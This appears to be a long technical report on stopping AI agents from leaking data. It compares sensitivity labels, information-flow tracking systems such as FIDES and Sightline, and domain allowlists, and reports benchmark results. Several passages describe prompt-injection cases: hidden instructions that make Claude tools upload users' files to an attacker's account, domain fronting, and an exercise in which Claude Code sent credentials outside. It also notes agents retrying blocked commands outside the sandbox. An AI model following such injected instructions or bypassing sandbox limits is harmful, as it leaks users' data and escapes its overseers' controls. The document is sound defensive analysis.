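Many files have never been classified by any of these methods. Purview classifies content when people create, open or share it, according to Microsoft's *information protection and governance* blog. Files that nobody has touched for years may therefore have no classification, although AI tools can still read them. Microsoft already sells a scan for such files. It plans to start previewing a service in January 2027 that rescans them when Microsoft improves its detectors or customers change their own.

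Checking labels now takes longer than applying them. Microsoft has raised the limit on automatic labelling from 100,000 to 500,000 files a day, so Purview could label all 67,000 of the invented company's flagged documents within a day. A person who spent one minute checking each flag would need about 28 working weeks.

Until that work is done, the outbound check needs a default for unlabelled data. The same invented company shows the choice:

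| Treatment of the archive | Sensitive documents left unprotected | Harmless documents restricted |
|---|---|---|
| No scan, unlabelled means public | 20,000 | 0 |
| No scan, unlabelled means secret | 0 | 980,000 |
| Scan, then unflagged means public | 2,000 | 49,000 |

Treating unlabelled data as public keeps agents useful but makes every gap in labelling a possible leak. Treating it as secret is safer, and it limits agents less than the table suggests, because an outbound check restricts only what an agent sends. The agent could still read an unlabelled file and summarise it for its user. But reading one such file would restrict everything the agent wrote afterwards in the same task, including an ordinary reply to a customer.

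A reasonable compromise is to set the default label by where the data came from. Pages from the open web can start as public, while files from the company's own storage start as readable only by the people who can already open them. In Microsoft Purview, administrators can similarly give a SharePoint library a default label, and can now extend it to files already in the library. This works well if the library has one purpose, but badly if people store all kinds of files in it.

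Another option is to restrict unclassified files only when they are about to leave. *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Updates* describes "just-in-time protection", which does this for SharePoint files. This avoids restricting large numbers of files in case an agent sends one of them. However, it protects only the file itself, and agents more often send text they have written from a file.

### Microsoft's planned control for Copilot Cowork

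Microsoft is extending its controls for Copilot Cowork in two stages, the first of which depends mainly on labels. A September 2026 entry in Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *Microsoft Purview* (2026) describes extending Copilot's label rules to Cowork and blocking prompts that contain recognised types of sensitive information. Microsoft planned general release for October. Hoitingh (2026), in *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview*, lists the extension to Cowork among the November updates.

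The next stage would keep unlabelled files and emails out of Cowork's answers if Purview had already classified their content as sensitive. It would therefore not exclude an old unlabelled file that Purview had never scanned. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) reported on 3 December that Microsoft gave an estimated date of January 2027 for both the preview and the general release.

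In an example from Microsoft's announcement of a similar control for Copilot, an employee asks Copilot to analyse an unlabelled financial planning document. Purview finds a bank routing number in it, and the company's rule stops Copilot from using the document. The plan would be just as confidential without the routing number, but a detector for bank details would then miss it.

The control would reduce the harm from missing labels, but it would repeat the classifier's errors. If the invented company used its classifier this way, Cowork would ignore 49,000 harmless documents and could still use 2,000 sensitive ones. Microsoft plans to improve its built-in detectors from January 2027, starting with more than 100 of the most widely used. Hoitingh (2026), in *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026*, advises companies to retest their rules when this happens, because even a more precise detector can cause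 unexpected blocks or gaps.

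## When correct labels block too much

An agent can become nearly useless even when every label is right. Suppose Alex gives his agent five errands. The first is to check that his new pay letter sets his pension contribution at 6%, and to forward the letter to the personnel department if it doesn't. The agent should then book a restaurant, confirm a delivery with a supplier, send Priya some train times and answer Marco's question about a football match.

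Only Alex and the personnel department may read the pay letter. Once the agent has opened it, the context label restricts everything the agent writes to those same readers. Under the permitted-flow rule, the agent can't send any of the other four messages without asking Alex, although none of them mentions his pay. If the agent had opened the pay letter last, all four would have gone out.

This problem is called label creep, and it also affects trust. One web page can make the whole context untrusted and stop the agent from making a payment that Alex requested. A design that lets a message out when it satisfies either rule would unblock Alex's four errands as long as the context stayed trusted. But the agent could then also mention his pay to Marco by mistake.

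### Dividing the work

Starting each errand with an empty context would solve Alex's problem, because his errands are unrelated. But many tasks have parts that depend on each other. If one agent reads a contract and another negotiates the delivery date, the first has to pass information from the contract to the second, and the label travels with that information.

Gregory and colleagues simulated this without a language model. They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, marked some calls as sensitive, and spread the calls over 5 to 20 agents that kept everything they received. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced a sensitive label or came after the agent had acquired one.

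Label creep fell as the number of agents rose, because each agent kept a separate context. It was also lower when agents communicated directly than when they went through a central coordinator, which picked up labels and passed them on to agents that didn't need the data. When four of 20 calls were sensitive, using a coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points. But linking every agent to every other takes 10 links for 5 agents and 190 for 20, and the software has to monitor them all.

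Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also reduced label creep. Labels still spread when agents communicated only with those that needed their results, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to declassify data. The simulation used random tasks, which may not resemble office work, so it is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

### Hiding data in variables

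An agent often needs to move data without reading it. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which uses two models. A planning model chooses the tools but never sees untrusted material. The software stores that material in variables, which the planning model refers to by name. A quarantined model can read the material but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, adds labels to this pattern. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, stores the quarantined model's answers in tagged variables, and checks a policy before each tool call. Girrens and Wang explain that the tags record where a value came from and who may receive it. A malicious email can change a variable's value but can't add a step to the program.

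The drawback is that the planning model must decide on its steps in advance. Kolluri and colleagues note that a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. Such an agent could forward a to-do list, but it couldn't work through a list of tasks it hadn't seen when it made its plan. Turning on the policies also almost halved the number of runs CaMeL completed in the banking test by Garby and colleagues.

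FIDES plans one step at a time instead. It hides only the parts of a tool's result that would raise the context label, so the planning model might see an email's date but not its text. Costa and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises three emails and posts the summary on Slack:

1. The planning model asks for the emails. The software puts their text in a variable and shows the model only its name.
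2. The planning model asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The software stores the summary in a second variable, with a label at least as strict as that of the emails.
3. The planning model asks to post the second variable to the user's colleague. The software checks the labels, inserts the text and sends it.

The emails can't influence the choice of tool or recipient, because the planning model never read them. They can still corrupt the text, for instance if instructions in one email make the quarantined model return an empty summary. Hiding data keeps its label from spreading to unrelated messages, but doesn't make the data itself any easier to share.

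If the planning model needs to read a hidden variable, FIDES lets it open the variable, which raises the context label as usual. This makes FIDES more flexible than CaMeL, but label creep returns if the model opens variables unnecessarily.

### Answers limited to a few bits

In Alex's first errand, the agent has to find out whether the pension contribution is wrong before it can decide whether to forward the letter, so hiding the whole letter isn't enough.

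FIDES can have the quarantined model read the letter while software restricts the model's output to "true" or "false". The label then records the answer's type as well as its secrecy and trust. Alex's company could deliberately declassify this small amount of information by writing a policy that lets the agent keep sending ordinary messages after it has seen a single true-or-false answer from a secret document.

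*L3M* (2026) points out that a quarantined model choosing among *N* options can leak at most log₂ *N* bits through that choice, regardless of how the model behaves or how much it has read.

| Permitted answer | Options | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| Schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply or forward the email | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| One restaurant from a list | 8 | 3 bits |
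| A four-digit number | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |
| Free text | Unlimited | No fixed limit |

*L3M* describes a way to use this limit with two agents. An agent without access to private data prepares a list of options, and an agent with access picks one. For example, the first could find eight restaurants, and the second could read Alex's medical notes and book one of the eight. Someone who knew the list and saw the booking would learn at most three bits about the notes.

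Several small answers can add up to a large leak, so the software has to keep a running total. In an example from *L3M*, an agent holds 64 bytes of private data and sends two 50-byte requests. It can have leaked at most the 64 bytes it held, even though it sent 100. Somebody still has to decide how much leakage is acceptable, and the number of bits is a poor guide to harm, since a single bit can reveal whether a company has agreed to a takeover.

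An attacker who writes the hidden text can also choose the answer. Costa and colleagues reasonably consider a true-or-false value unlikely to carry a prompt injection, because one bit can't contain instructions. But it can still trigger an action that the planning model has already prepared. If the question is whether a customer wants to close an account, a false "yes" could lead the agent to close it.

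Blocked actions can leak hidden data too. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a Dual LLM agent in which the software blocks every attempt to send private notes. An attacker who can see the contents of the blocked requests still learns about the notes whenever the quarantined model's answer depends on them. Showing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless in that design. Error messages and shared logs should therefore leave out the contents of blocked requests.

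### How FIDES performed on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals from AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. The tasks belong to four simulated environments, called suites, for office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers paired each task with every attack goal in the same suite. They reviewed the apparently successful attacks by hand and removed those that the benchmark had misclassified or that did no harm.

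| Agent | Successful attacks without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables that the model can pass on but never open | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

Policy checks stopped the attacks on the basic agent as completely as those on FIDES. The reason to hide data is therefore to recover some of the legitimate work that the checks would otherwise block. Task completion without attacks shows how far this succeeded:

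| Suite | Basic, no checks | Basic, with checks | FIDES, no checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average of the suites | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

The checks lowered the basic agent's task completion rate by 42 percentage points on average, and FIDES recovered 8 of those points. It helped most on Slack and office tasks. It did much worse than the basic agent on travel tasks, because the policy already allowed most of the necessary tools in an untrusted context, which left little to recover, and because GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks and averaged 16 points higher than the basic agent across the suites.

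In other failures, the policy worked as intended. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment. A prompt injection also relies on the agent following instructions in what it reads, so the software blocks the payment once the agent has read an untrusted file. Even a better model can't complete such a task unless the policy changes or a person steps in.

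Some successes were lucky. In one banking task, the agent had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The software hid the transaction descriptions, but the agent saw a large amount, assumed the payment was suspicious and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

The researchers assigned the labels themselves, so the test doesn't measure how accurately anyone can label data. They marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive in a field with the wrong trust label. They inferred who could read an email from its sender and recipients.

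The test also does not show how well FIDES would handle Alex's pay letter. In this evaluation, FIDES hid data only because it was untrusted, never because it was confidential. The researchers also left out the restricted answers, which they found unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks. The 8-point gain is therefore evidence that an agent can recover some of the work blocked by trust labels, but it does not measure how much an agent could recover of the work blocked by confidentiality labels.

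### Counting the approvals an agent needs

Comparing a restricted agent with an unrestricted one can make labels look more expensive than they are. Many companies wouldn't let an agent make payments or send messages entirely on its own, so without labels a person would have to approve these actions. Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures that take this into account. One is the total number of approvals in the tasks an agent completes. The other is the share of tasks it completes with at most *k* approvals:

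TCR@*k* = tasks completed with at most *k* approvals / all tasks

TCR stands for task completion rate, and TCR@0 covers tasks completed with no human help.

Prudentia is a version of FIDES that shows the planning model the labels and each tool's policy. Before Prudentia opens a hidden variable, its instructions tell it to explain why it needs to and list the actions it will take afterwards. It can then either ask the user to endorse the data, which keeps the context trusted, or open the variable without asking and seek approval later for any action that breaks a rule.

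Endorsement is the better choice when many restricted actions will follow, but it interrupts the user needlessly when none will. In one run, the user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link for resetting a password. The task only required showing the user this information, so Prudentia opened the variables without endorsement and finished with no approvals.

The researchers tested four agents on AgentDojo. The basic agent had no labels and asked for approval before every consequential action. The approvals in this table are totals for all completed tasks, averaged over five runs.

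| Agent | o3-mini, completed without help | o3-mini, approvals | GPT-5, completed without help | GPT-5, approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 24.3% | 48.2 | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| Simple labels | 35.5% | 32.4 | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | 16.4 | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With o3-mini, even simple labels reduced the number of approvals by a third without changing the number of tasks the agent completed. Prudentia's advantage depended on the model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed only 42.5% of tasks without help, compared with 50.3% for FIDES, apparently because GPT-4o was worse at planning around the rules. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed fewer than a fifth as many approvals as FIDES. These models all date from 2025 or earlier. The improvement from o3-mini to GPT-5 suggests that a current model would require even fewer unnecessary approvals, though the same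 policy limits would apply.

The extra planning used far more text. With GPT-4o, the average task cost 0.4 to 1.1 cents with simple labels and 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia, depending on the suite. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce this cost.

On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. However, the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. The agent could do either without reading what other people had written, so these tasks are an easy case for hidden variables.

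People don't reliably approve legitimate actions or catch attacks, as the experiment by Hossain and colleagues showed, but the approval counts are based on the assumption that they always do both. A mistaken endorsement is especially harmful because it applies to everything the agent does with the data afterwards.

### Why declassification needs a separate decision each time

Prudentia has no equivalent shortcut for confidential data, so Alex can't declassify the pay letter once and have the agent finish his errands. Kolluri and colleagues argue that the right decision depends on the situation.

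When users endorse an email, they judge whether its contents are safe to act on, and that judgement can hold for several actions. Permission to release a secret is harder to reuse because it depends on who will receive it. Alex might be happy to send his pay letter to a mortgage adviser but not to Marco. If he declassified the letter for the adviser, its label would no longer block it from being sent to anyone else.

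*Agent libOS* also ties each release to the version of the source data, so an approval doesn't carry over if the source changes. Separate approvals are safer, but if Alex's company enforced permitted flow in every context, he might still have to approve each of his four unrelated messages.

Prudentia's own rules are less strict, because a message has to satisfy only one of two rules, trusted action or permitted flow. Endorsing an email keeps the context trusted, so the agent can then send confidential data to someone who isn't allowed to read it, without asking the user again. A user who is asked only whether the email is trustworthy wouldn't be told about this consequence. A company that uses endorsement should check confidentiality separately.

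### Labels that persist between requests

Developers may be tempted to limit label creep by discarding labels at the end of each request, but anything the agent has saved would then return unlabelled. Girrens and Wang give the example of an agent that saves a supplier's invoice on Monday, after an attacker has replaced the bank account number in it. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday".

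The SPA system stores each result in three parts: the value, its label and a description. For example, the planning model might see the description "invoice from Acme" but not the account number or the label. If its plan uses the invoice, SPA restores the original label and checks the plan before running any tools. This check keeps the untrusted account number out of a payment.

This also limits label creep, because a stored result restricts only the parts of a plan that depend on it. An agent with a hundred confidential results in memory can still send a public train timetable.

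To test SPA, Girrens and Wang divided each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, with later requests depending on earlier results. They used GPT-5.4-nano, a small model, as both the planning model and the quarantined model.

| Measure | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks, single request | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| Completed tasks, several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
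| Successful attacks, single request | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, several requests | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Reuse of a stored result when one was available | 95.4% | 89.9% |

The agent usually found and reused the stored result it needed, even though it couldn't see the contents, so memory with labels seems workable. The drawback is that the label checks rejected about 45% of the plans in the multi-request test. In the single-request test, they prevented only four successful attacks out of 949 attempts.

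The trade-off looks poor partly because making a complete plan before reading anything had already stopped nearly all of these attacks. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attacks rarely tested memory, because few of the planted instructions were relevant to a later request. Labels can stop attacks that planning in advance can't, such as a changed bank account number, which contains no instructions. The two attacks counted as successful in the multi-request runs with label checks also appear to be scoring errors, since SPA had rejected the plans in those runs.

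SPA doesn't ask a person for help when a plan fails, so some of the lost tasks might need only an endorsement. Girrens and Wang also suggest setting separate requirements for each input to a tool and labelling individual fields, so that an untrusted comment on an invoice wouldn't affect the label on a trusted date.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

Another remedy is to drop the labels of inputs that had no effect on the output. In the method by Siddiqui and colleagues, the model writes its answer again using only the messages that seemed to affect it. RTBAS, published by Zhong and colleagues in 2025, is instead meant to identify the data that influenced each tool call, using either a second model as a judge or the planning model's attention.

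Mistakes are more dangerous when the model doesn't regenerate its answer. If RTBAS wrongly decides that the pay letter had no effect, the agent may send text that it wrote with the letter in its context, under a label that no longer protects the letter's contents.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of mistake less common. Their tool measures how much attention a model paid to each input while writing its output. A model can attend strongly to text it doesn't use, so attention alone is not enough to identify the inputs it used. They also proved that an input that receives very little attention can still decide the answer, so no attention cut-off is completely safe.

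Sightline learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate that an input was actually used. The user chooses what share of the inputs that mattered the tool may miss, such as 1% or 5%, and the tool sets its threshold on a further set of examples. The average miss rate should then stay within that limit if future cases resemble the examples.

On AgentDojo tasks with a Qwen3-8B agent, Sightline removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels and missed 3.9% of the real dependencies. The researchers' own version of RTBAS's method removed at most 15.7%. When they combined Sightline with a rule against consequential actions based on untrusted data, it blocked all 34 attempted attack actions. Sightline also handled duplicate information, which makes methods that remove one passage and look for a change unreliable. With two extra copies of a passage in the prompt, Sightline ranked the original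 above an unrelated passage at least 99% of the time, compared with 54% to 69% for the removal method.

These are good results for a method that takes only 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call. It can also analyse a closed model's output, with similar accuracy, by having an open model read the same text. But a miss rate of 3.9% means that about one real dependency in 26 loses its label. That may be acceptable for reducing false alarms about ordinary business data, but it would be hard to accept for trade secrets or medical records. An attacker also wouldn't supply text that resembled the examples. The agent test covered only 120 turns from a small model.

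### Graded labels

Software could record how strongly each source influenced the output, instead of either keeping or dropping each label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes this as one answer to what it calls label explosion, where every piece of data ends up labelled as "everything". A reply to Marco might carry a high value for his message and a very low one for the pay letter. The outbound check could then allow the reply, even though the agent had read the pay letter.

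The proposal is an untested research direction. It could draw evidence from removing inputs to see what changes, or from studying the calculations inside the model. The paper also lists two general difficulties with label tracking that graded labels wouldn't remove. Someone must authorise exceptions securely, and the software must decide which pieces of text should have their own labels. The second is difficult because a language model processes a stream of tokens with no markers showing where one secret ends and another begins.

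*GIF* (2026) describes a working system that comes close to the proposal. The system estimates how much information flows from each labelled token to the output. It can block an output if the estimate exceeds a threshold, or give the estimate to another model that decides whether to allow the action.

Xu and colleagues found a serious weakness in this kind of estimate. The estimate contains the factor 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token it wrote. If a confidential file makes the model 99.9% sure that the answer is "yes", that factor is 0.001, so the file's estimated influence is close to zero even though the file determined the answer. When they set GIF to miss 5% of real dependencies overall, all its misses were among the most confident fifth of outputs, where it missed 27.4%. Sightline missed 10.1% in that group. Xu and colleagues built Sightline, the competing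 tool, but the factor 1 − *p* is a clear reason to expect GIF to have this problem.

Cai and colleagues attach a value between 0 and 1 to their labels. This value measures confidence that data came from a particular source, not how much information the output contains. A policy that used it to measure the amount of information could release a complete secret because the secret's source was uncertain.

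Even with a perfect measure of information, the company would still have to choose a limit. A four-digit door code contains only about 13 bits, so a limit that allowed a useful summary of a confidential report could also allow the code. The software would also have to count what it had already released, or an agent could send a long document as a series of messages that each stayed below the limit.

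## Labels compared with blocking by domain

Every major vendor of AI agents already offers some form of blocking by domain, according to PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026). Domain blocking could not have stopped the GitHub leak, but it needs no labels and covers traffic that never passes through an outbound check.

### How a domain list works

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, a part of a computer with limited access to everything outside it. The sandbox's only route to the internet is through a firewall or a proxy (a program that relays traffic). A program in the sandbox gives the name of the site it is trying to contact, and the proxy relays the traffic only if that name is on the list of allowed sites.

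Most web traffic is encrypted, but the site's name usually isn't. AWS's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* explains that its firewall reads the name from the Server Name Indication field, which the program sends while setting up the encrypted connection. The firewall therefore has to let a connection begin before deciding whether to cut it off. An entry on the firewall's domain list can cover a single host or, with a wildcard, every host under a domain.

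Claude Code uses a similar proxy when it runs on a user's own computer. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the operating system enforces the restriction, so it also applies to any program that a command starts. If a command requests a site that isn't on the list, the user can refuse the request, allow it once or add the site permanently. Administrators can have the software refuse such requests automatically.

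The program opening the connection supplies the domain name, so the name can be false. Anthropic warns about domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted site to open the connection and then requests a different site inside the encrypted part. A company can guard against this with a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic. AWS points out that an agent could also look up a blocked site's IP address and connect to it directly, so it recommends filtering lookups too. Filtering them would also help against lookups that themselves carry data, as in the ping attack on Claude Code.

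### Defaults in three coding agents

| Product | What the agent can reach by default | What the restriction doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in the cloud | A list of common development sites | MCP connectors, and GitHub, which has a separate proxy |
| Codex in the cloud | Nothing while the agent is working | Scripts that prepare the computer beforehand |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list | MCP servers and set-up steps |

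Claude Code's default access level is called "Trusted". The list of allowed domains in Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* has well over 150 entries, including sites for downloading software, code-hosting services and the main cloud platforms. Users can instead choose no access, full access or their own list. Even when they choose no access, Claude Code can contact Anthropic's service, because the model runs there.

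Codex is stricter. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, set-up scripts have full internet access, but the connection is off by default once the agent takes over. A user who turns it on can start with an empty list of allowed domains, a preset list of about 70, or no restriction. The standard sandbox for Codex on a user's own computer also keeps the network off.

Copilot's firewall is on by default, and so is a list of sites that Copilot may need to download software from. When the firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the address and the command responsible. GitHub says the firewall protects against common scenarios, but that sophisticated attacks may get past it and customers shouldn't treat it as a comprehensive security solution.

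The exceptions in the table matter for office work because an agent typically sends mail or posts messages through an MCP connector. In Claude Code, connector traffic goes through Anthropic's servers instead of the session's own network, so the domain list has no effect on it. A label check works best on connector traffic, because each message is a separate tool call with a recipient that software can look up.

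### One answer for each destination

A domain list depends only on where data is going. A label check also depends on which data it is. Suppose a company's agent handles a press release, a customer's contract and a salary file, and the company wants these rules:

| | Payroll provider | Customer's server | News site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer's contract | No | Yes | No |
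| Salary file | Yes | No | No |

A domain list can give only one answer for each column, whatever the content. The company has to list the payroll provider and the customer so that the agent can do its work, but the agent can then also send the contract to the payroll provider and the salaries to the customer. If the company leaves the news site off the list, the agent can't send it even the press release, which is public, and the list is wrong in three of the nine cells.

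There are 2⁹ = 512 ways to fill in a table of this size. Labels that specify permitted recipients can express all of them, while a domain list can express only 2³ = 8.

A list of allowed domains is a special case of the label check. Let *L* be the set of listed domains, with each domain treated as a single recipient. Under the list, the agent may send data to domain *d* exactly when *d* ∈ *L*. Under the permitted-flow rule, it may send a piece of data *x* to *d* exactly when *d* ∈ *S*(*x*), where *S*(*x*) is the set of recipients that may have *x*. If every piece of data has the same label, with *S*(*x*) = *L*, the two rules are equivalent.

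This also explains why a domain list needs no propagation. When an agent combines two sources, the permitted recipients are the intersection of the two sources' lists, and *L* ∩ *L* is still *L*, so the software can ignore what the agent has read.

The equivalence covers the rules but not where software applies them. A domain list applies to network connections, while the label checks in FIDES and Microsoft's prototypes apply to tool calls. Some of the list's advantages come entirely from that difference.

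### Files sent to an outsider's account

SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* describes an October 2025 finding that hidden instructions could make Claude's code tool send a user's files to an outsider's account on an approved Anthropic domain. Willison's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) describes a January 2026 finding that hidden instructions could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, do the same. Claude Cowork is a separate product from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork.

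Anthropic at first closed the researcher Johann Rehberger's report about the code tool, calling the problem a model safety issue and not a security vulnerability. After he published his findings, the company told him that such reports were in scope.

Anthropic has since changed Cowork. *How we contain Claude across products* describes a new proxy that intercepts Cowork's requests to Anthropic's service and passes only those that carry the session's own token, a credential issued for that session. A request for anyone else's account now fails, even though it goes to an approved domain. The proxy runs inside Cowork's virtual machine, the simulated computer where Cowork runs commands, because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's software. Anthropic doesn't say whether the code tool has this proxy too.

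Anthropic had thought of its list of approved domains as a filter on destinations. It now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant", because approving a domain gives the agent every function the domain offers. Cowork needed Anthropic's domain to run the model, but that domain also accepted file uploads to any customer's account.

Labels alone would not necessarily have prevented these leaks. A label check would have allowed them, as the list did, if it had treated Anthropic's domain as a single recipient already entitled to the user's files. SPIDES, the browser system described earlier, treats each website as a single reader. To stop such a leak, a label check has to identify the account that will receive the data, and Anthropic's token rule does this without labels.

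### Narrowing the list

Defenders of domain lists can fairly reply that Cowork's original list was just too broad. Several products now let companies restrict an entry to part of a site or to certain operations.

The easiest improvement is to list exact hosts. Many cloud companies put all their customers under one domain, so a wildcard entry meant for a company's own storage also matches an attacker's. AWS warns of this for its own domain, which covers public storage and programs belonging to any customer. Claude Code's default list includes a wildcard entry for that domain. For stricter control, AWS suggests reaching its services over private connections and listing only the specific outside domains the agent needs.

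Copilot also accepts entries for a particular path on a site. A company can let Copilot download from one project's folder on a package server but not from another's. Since encryption hides the path, a proxy that reads only the site's name can't enforce a rule like this.

OpenAI lets users limit Codex's web requests to the types that normally only retrieve information. This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request to retrieve a page can still carry data in its address. PromptArmor notes that some online forms, including Google's, accept answers submitted in the address.

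Claude Code's GitHub proxy is the strictest of these controls. It keeps the user's real credentials outside the virtual machine, limits requests to repositories attached to the session, and lets the agent push code only to its current branch. Even so, Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web* warns that a session can access any repository the connected GitHub account can see. It advises teams to restrict access on GitHub itself, so a company shouldn't rely on the proxy alone to keep its repositories separate.

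These measures would prevent many leaks and are worth having whether or not a company uses labels. But they only define the allowed destinations more narrowly, and the agent may still send anything it has to any of them. For example, a rule that confines the agent to the company's own messaging account stops it from sending data to strangers, but still lets it send Priya's sales figures to Marco.

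A company can partly divide its data by running separate sessions. In Claude Code, each cloud environment has its own domain list. One environment could hold salary files and reach only the payroll provider, while another could browse the web but hold nothing private. In effect, this gives each session a single label before it starts. This is much easier to get right than tracking labels through a task, and it suits work that can be split into separate sessions. It doesn't help with Alex's inbox, where messages with different readers arrive together.

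### Seven cases

The table assumes that the label check applies permitted flow in every context and treats unapproved hosts as public channels, as Microsoft suggests. The labels are correct except where noted.

| What the agent tries to do | Domain list | Label check |
|---|---|---|
| Send a confidential file to an unknown server | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Send the file to an outsider's account on an approved service | Allows it | Blocks it if the software can identify the account |
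| Send sales figures to the wrong colleague | Allows it | Blocks it |
| Send a secret that has no label | Blocks it unless the site is listed | Depends on the default label |
| Send public data to a new site | Blocks it | Allows it |
| Use a confidential term in a web search | Allows it if the search engine is listed | Blocks it |
| Run a program that opens its own connection | Blocks it unless the site is listed | Usually misses it |

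Both controls stop the agent from sending the file to an unknown server, but the domain list does so regardless of whether anyone has labelled the file or who asked the agent to send it.

Anthropic tested a case like this in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step that sent login credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that check for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's environment would work in this situation, such as blocking the connection or keeping the credentials out of reach.

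A label system that requires only one of the two rules, trusted action or permitted flow, would not stop the theft here, because it would treat sending the credentials as the user's own decision. Applying the permitted flow rule even in trusted contexts would stop it if the credentials were labeled correctly and the command went through the check. A domain list would stop it even if neither condition were met.

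An ordinary domain list can't distinguish the company's account from an outsider's account on the same service. A label check can, but only if the tool reports which account will receive the data. For an email, the address is enough. For an upload to cloud storage, the software may have to determine who owns the storage and who else can open it. A domain list narrowed to allow only the company's own account gives the same result here as a label check.

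A domain list can't stop Alex's agent from emailing the wrong colleague without also blocking the right one, because the agent reaches Priya and Marco through the same server, account and operation. This is the clearest case for labels, since refining the list wouldn't help unless it also took account of the data. If the mail tool is a connector, the message may bypass the domain list entirely.

If unlabelled data counts as public, as it does by default for tools in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the label check lets an agent send an unlabelled payroll database anywhere. A domain list still stops the agent from sending it to unlisted sites. This helps because gaps in labelling are common and classifiers miss some secrets. If the company sets the default to private instead, the label check protects the data better than the list does, because it also blocks listed sites that shouldn't have the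 data.

Suppose an agent has to submit a published report to a conference website that nobody has approved. A label check allows this because the report is already public, while a domain list blocks it until someone adds the site. Blocking the site can still be useful, because a site that receives data can also send some back. Anthropic notes that its domain list stops commands from downloading malicious scripts from unapproved domains. A label check would mark the site's reply as untrusted, which restricts what the agent does next but doesn't make a downloaded program safe to run.

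An agent that has read about a confidential takeover plan might search for the target company's name together with the word "acquisition", which would reveal the plan to the search engine's owner. OpenAI's preset list includes Google's main domain, so a Codex user who chose that list would have approved the destination. Allowing only requests that retrieve information wouldn't help, because a search retrieves information.

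Microsoft's suggested rule that search terms must be public would stop the leak. But once the agent had read the takeover plan, the rule would also block a search for train times, because of label creep.

An agent may run a software installer that downloads other programs, one of which contacts a server on its own. The label check applies only to the tool call that runs the installer, so it has no chance to stop that later connection. The sandbox can still block the connection because its restrictions apply to every program the command starts. It therefore protects against a malicious software package even when nobody has tampered with the agent's instructions.

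Since shell commands are so hard to label, this is probably the strongest reason to keep a domain list for agents that run programs.

Claude Code's commands don't always run inside its sandbox. If the sandbox can't start on a user's computer, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. If a sandbox restriction makes a command fail, Claude may also try to run it outside the sandbox, though this normally requires the user's permission. Administrators can turn off both behaviours, and should if their company depends on the domain list.

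### Work, upkeep and refusals

A domain list takes far less work to set up than labels do. Coding agents come with one, and AWS's template for a firewalled agent typically takes about ten minutes to install. An agent's traffic can also go through the firewall a company uses for its other programs, so many companies will already have the equipment and someone who understands it. OpenAI admits, though, that finding the right domains might take "some trial and error".

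Labels require decisions about the data as well as the destinations. Developers have to configure Microsoft's gateway for every tool, and existing files need labels too. A small team could have a useful domain list in a day, but labelling a whole company's data takes much longer.

Both controls need maintenance. Websites often load parts of a page from other domains, and AWS says its own documentation may not display fully until an administrator allows two more domains. These extra entries can weaken the list, because content delivery networks, which store copies of files for many websites, may also host an attacker's files. Lists also tend to grow, because people add sites to fix immediate problems and removing one later might break something. Copilot's warnings at least show which command needed the site.

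Labels go out of date when people change jobs, plans become public or a tool starts returning a new kind of data. Software can keep lists of readers current by looking them up at each check, but someone has to review the other labels.

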